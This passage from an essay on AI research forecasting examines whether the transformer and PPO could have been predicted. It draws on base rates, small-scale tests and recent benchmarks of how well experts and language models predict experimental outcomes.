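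| 2 (transformer and PPO) | 45% | 0.24 to 7.2 | 7% to 89% |

A forecaster who needs a single number could average over the possible rates. If every rate seemed equally likely before the count, one advance in ten years gives a 1 − (10/13)², or 41 per cent, chance of another within three years. That starting assumption accounts for the entire rise from 26 to 41 per cent, which shows how little the count contributes to the estimate.

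The intervals do not account for two further problems. Choosing a decade because it contains the transformer leads to an overestimate of the rate. The rate has also probably changed since 2017, because the field now has far more researchers and chips. The calculation is a reason not to treat another large advance within three years as certain or impossible, but it cannot support a precise forecast.

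### Predicting the direction and the design

People who start a research project think its direction is promising, so the project is a kind of forecast. By this standard, several groups foresaw the transformer's direction. DeepMind and Facebook had built translation models without recurrence before June 2017, and Uszkoreit had worked on a model that compared sentences using attention alone.

The direction left many designs open, and in May 2017 the best evidence favored convolution over self-attention. Facebook's convolutional translator, ConvS2S, had just scored slightly higher than GNMT, while nobody had shown that self-attention alone could translate well. Even the transformer's designers did not foresee their model's final form, since they reached it partly by trial and error.

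PPO's direction was easier to predict. TRPO worked well but was awkward to program, so a simpler method that still kept the new policy near the old one was an obvious goal. The choice of clipping over a KL penalty was harder to predict, because clipping did only slightly better in experiments and there was no theoretical reason to expect that it would.

Recent experiments with AI systems show the same difference between finding a research direction and designing a specific method. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by language models with the work that human researchers pursued in the same areas, such as code generation and machine learning systems. The models were worse at choosing concrete approaches than at finding the directions people were working on. Even with up to 17 times as many proposals, their results levelled off well below the human level.

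The benchmark measures whether proposals agree with other researchers, not whether they are right. In May 2017, a proposal to rely on self-attention alone would have agreed with very few researchers. But when experts reviewed the models' proposals without knowing who had written them, they gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper. This suggests that most of the unusual proposals were probably weak rather than overlooked opportunities.

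Parallel work makes it likely that someone else would have found something like the transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the stronger claim that the discovery could not have been delayed for long. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, then by 2026 even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM, perhaps by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one. More compute would then make up for poor judgement about which ideas to try.

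These factors are illustrative and are based on a comparison with an old LSTM. Without the transformer, researchers would have spent those nine years improving recurrent and convolutional networks, and the gap would be smaller. The argument also concerns whether people would have found the transformer eventually, not whether anyone could have predicted it. Someone certain in 2016 that a better architecture would appear within ten years still could not have said which one to fund.

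### Recognising an advance in small tests

Gundlach and colleagues argue that ideas whose benefits grow with scale are hard to identify early. They may look modest in small tests, and researchers learn their value only after spending a lot of compute. Limits on compute would then slow the discovery of good algorithms as well as their use. The correction to the balance between parameters and data is an example, because the old rule and the new one give nearly the same result between about 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP.

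Small tests can also be too favorable. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering the training text helps at low compute but no filtering works best with enough compute. A laboratory therefore can't solve the problem by adopting everything that looks promising in a small test.

The transformer was easy to recognise as an advance, because its base model beat every earlier system on the English-to-German translation test after only 12 hours of training.

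Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that much smaller tests could have revealed an advantage. A transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15 FLOP, and at that loss the version closest to the 2017 design needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute. At the speed Vaswani and colleagues assumed for their GPUs, 10^15 FLOP takes less than two minutes on a single chip, and the LSTM would need about ten minutes. Tiny networks use chips less fully than large ones, so the real times would be longer, but such a test would still have cost almost nothing.

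The difficulty would have been finding settings that worked. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with plain gradient descent and batches larger than 128. The first conference reviewer also found that plain gradient descent worked for an LSTM but seemed to fail for the transformer. A team that tested self-attention in 2016 with the optimiser it used for LSTMs could easily have concluded that self-attention was a bad idea. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might have narrowed the gap, so a small test can give misleading results for either network.

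Small tests could not have shown how large the advantage would become. The estimated gain is about 6-fold in the smallest comparison and 352-fold at 2023 compute budgets. In 2017, researchers were already measuring how loss falls with more data, so a laboratory could in principle have trained both networks at several sizes and extrapolated the curves. But small errors in the slopes would have made the extrapolation very uncertain.

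Researchers still disagree about the size of more recent advances. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from mixture-of-experts layers at a constant factor of 2. Forethought points to two other studies in which the gain grows with compute, but one gives a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP.

PPO's later importance was harder to foresee than the transformer's. In 2017 researchers could test PPO on simulated robots and games, but not on a language model good enough to benefit from it. The large pretrained models needed to test its main future use arrived only after the transformer. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers seems to work badly in small models, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. If a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts, a batch of a few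 hundred attempts will usually contain nothing to reinforce.

### Tests of predicting research results

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and language models could predict which of two competing ideas from conference papers had done better on several benchmarks. Twenty-five experts in natural language processing judged 45 pairs, with five experts voting on each, and the majority chose the better idea 48.9 per cent of the time. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to look up older papers chose correctly 64.4 per cent of the time.

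These percentages correspond to 22 and 29 correct answers out of 45. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35 to 63 per cent, so the test doesn't rule out that they do better than chance. The experts spent only nine minutes on each judgement, far less than a laboratory would spend before starting a project. Selecting the most accurate expert on each topic after the test raised the score to 60 per cent, but this partly selects for luck.

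The trained system did better on the full set of 1,585 pairs, scoring 77 per cent. Wen and colleagues report that ordinary models did no better than chance, but their scoring rule makes this doubtful. They asked each model about every pair twice, reversing the order of the ideas the second time, and counted the model as correct only if it chose the better idea both times. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25 per cent, and GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored about 52 per cent.

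Researchers tend not to write papers about methods that failed, so published ideas are an unrepresentative sample. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for another study, and its accuracy was 63.6 per cent. This is a more realistic test of foresight, but the sample is small.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got a similar result with a much smaller model. Their 8-billion-parameter model, trained on past comparisons, chose the better of two ideas 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. They left out pairs with nearly equal scores, which would have been the hardest to predict.

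Such a system might have predicted in May 2017 that self-attention would beat convolution at translation, but it would not have predicted the size of the improvement, or that the same design would later work for images and general-purpose language models. Asking a current model would not test this, because its training data describes the transformer many times. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that, for this reason, rediscovering a known result is weak evidence. Testing a model trained only on text from before June 2017 would be better, but the strongest evidence comes from predictions recorded before anyone knows the answer.

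*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict how much a change to a program would affect its score. Language models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Half of the changes were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then read each change and its code and predicted the new score.

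The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 per cent of the changes. It was much worse at predicting how far, and its predictions explained only about half of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.49). When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, the model had predicted an improvement of only about 1.2 on average. All five models showed this pattern, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a systematic underestimate of large effects.

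However, any forecaster with incomplete information will underestimate the largest effects, because it can't fully distinguish the best ideas from those that are merely good. Looking at the same data from the other side gives a different impression. The slope of predicted change against actual change was 0.61, and dividing R² by it gives the slope of actual against predicted:

0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80.

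When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1 standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. For the other four models, the average was between 0.6 and 0.75. The models' predictions were too low for the ideas that turned out best, but too high for the ideas they ranked highest. Similarly, even an excellent forecaster in 2017 would probably have underestimated the transformer and overestimated several of its rivals.

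People make a similar mistake when they judge ideas by how new they seem. *rTaste* (2026) describes two studies in which experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people. The models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas.

Experts can sometimes tell which results they can predict. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well experts and language models predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. Experts were right about 20 per cent of the time, and language models 14 to 26 per cent. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the experiments they considered least predictable to about 80 per cent on those they considered most predictable. If this also holds in machine learning, then when an expert says that nobody can tell whether a new architecture will work, that is useful information and a good reason to run the experiment.

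Choosing good experiments well may matter more than predicting their results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well people and models choose experiments on eight research problems. The person or model designed experiments, a separate AI system programmed and ran them, and the designer used the results to plan the next ones. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip. The measure resembles the compute-equivalent gain. A designer who reaches the expert's score in half the chip time gets a multiplier of 2.

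The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 over the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, which do not depend on how quickly the models reached them, have doubled only about every 15 months.

The chip time in these tests would have been enough to run the transformer paper's experiments. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, it performs about 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP in 40 hours, slightly more than Barnett's estimate for all the experiments in the paper. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the designers' problems for them, and deliberately picked ones with quick, clear feedback. The transformer's designers had to decide for themselves that removing recurrence was worth their time, and they could not have learned from any experiment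 of that size how valuable the result would be at a million times the compute.
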